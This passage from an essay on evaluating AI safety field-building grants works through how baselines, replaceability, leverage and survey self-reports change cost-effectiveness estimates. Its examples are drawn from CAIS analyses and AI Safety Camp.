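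The baseline deserves at least as much suspicion. CAIS assumed that without the grant, the scientist would have spent the year on research irrelevant to safety. Its companion paper, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), makes a very different assumption about the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered a contest to detect trojans. It supposes that half of them were already likely to work on trojans, which gives their research an average relevance of 5.05 without the contest. Applying that baseline to the funded scientist halves the benefit:

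| What the scientist would have done without the grant | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Research irrelevant to safety (CAIS's assumption) | 84 | 170 |
| Adversarial robustness | 76 | 150 |
| The contest entrants' usual mix | 42 | 83 |
| The same trojans research, with other funding | 0 | 0 |

The funded scientist comes out ahead of the student group under CAIS's assumption, 170 to 140, but well behind it under the contest entrants' baseline. A funder's records may not show whether a grant moved a safety researcher out of an irrelevant job or paid her for what she was already doing.

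CAIS assumed that the contest itself shifted 2 percent of the entrants' later research towards trojans. Half of that research would have been on trojans anyway, so the assumed shift raised average relevance only from 5.05 to 5.15. If the organisers had claimed credit for all of the entrants' later research, k would have been 0.02.

Small shifts can still produce large effects per dollar when the programme is cheap. CAIS estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference added 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million, assuming it moved many researchers very slightly towards safety. That assumed shift would have to be about 170 times too large for the event to be only as cost-effective as the funded scientist. However, the true shift could be zero, and the estimate came from asking practitioners what they thought participants worked on before and after. A footnote in the paper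 calls this "not a robust method" and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

One commenter asked which inputs rested on evidence from the programmes and which on CAIS's own views. CAIS had already described most of them as first-pass guesses, and noted that switching between two plausible views on the relevance of different topics could change a result by a factor of 1,000. The range for k in the training example, from 0.1 to 0.5, spans only a factor of five. Disagreement about which research helps therefore affects the absolute estimate far more than replaceability does. But when two programmes train people for the same topics, k still affects the comparison between them, because only the relevance cancels out.

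The with-and-without comparison covers only the participants, not other funders or other candidates for the same jobs. Multiplying by the 0.8 and 0.6 from the training example reduces the estimate for the stipends from 340 to 163 QARYs per $1 million, and the estimate for Atlas from 4.7 to 2.3. The stipends still rank higher if the same factors apply to both, but a stipend for a student who already has a research project may be easier to replace than a programme that finds teenagers.

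Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has since made a broader case for this kind of work, based on surveys, conversations and what *The case for AI safety capacity building work* calls the multiplier effect, the idea that someone who recruits and trains others can add more than they would by doing the work themselves. With a k of 0.29, a recruiter who gives up a career of direct work has to place more than 3.5 people as productive as herself to add more than she gave up. Many programmes report far more placements than that per member of staff, so the argument can hold with a low k, though not one as low as 0.02.

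### Five common errors

Even with reasonable inputs, an estimate can go wrong if it discounts one option but not its rival. After the two corrections, the undergraduate stipends produce 163 QARYs per $1 million, which looks slightly worse than the funded scientist's 170. But other funders might have paid for the scientist too. Applying the same factor of 0.8 reduces the scientist's figure to about 136, which puts the stipends ahead again. A sceptic can easily make this error by examining the programme under review and taking the alternative at face value.

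Discounting twice for the same replacement comes from the opposite problem, being too eager to make corrections. Suppose the foundation arrived at the 0.595 by asking employers how many additional researchers they had because of the programme. Their answers would already allow for the other candidates they could have hired. Multiplying by 0.6 to allow for those candidates again would cut k from 0.48 to 0.29 and raise the break-even risk from 2.1 to 3.5 percent. The same error is harder to notice with CAIS's 20 percent time discount. CAIS justifies that rate partly by arguing that early work is harder to replace because few people are doing it, so an evaluator who uses it should not also discount later work because the field will be more crowded.

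Some estimates treat displaced resources as worthless. If the other funder's freed money did no good, the first factor in the training example would be 0.6, k would be 0.21 and the break-even risk would be 4.7 percent. The central estimate gives some value to the freed money but none to whatever the displaced candidates do instead. If they find other safety work that is half as useful, the third factor rises from 0.6 to 0.8, k rises to 0.38 and the break-even risk falls to 2.6 percent.

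Leaving out leverage makes a grant look worse than it is. Suppose the programme's early results persuade a new donor to add $2.5 million that would otherwise have gone to an opera house, and that this money does as much good per dollar as the original grant. The benefit grows by a quarter, so k rises from 0.29 to 0.36 and the break-even risk falls from 3.5 to 2.8 percent. In a real case of leverage, AI Safety Camp's follow-on projects raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants, although some of that money would probably have gone to other safety projects.

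Treating self-reports as measurements causes the largest numerical error. Of the 24 people who answered Holton and Yagudin's survey, four said that AI Safety Camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 16.7 percent of respondents, but only 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if it was pivotal for no one else. For a year with 100 participants and a budget of $300,000, the cost per new researcher is about $18,000 at the first rate and $190,000 at the second. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 percent, which gives $30,000 to $60,000.
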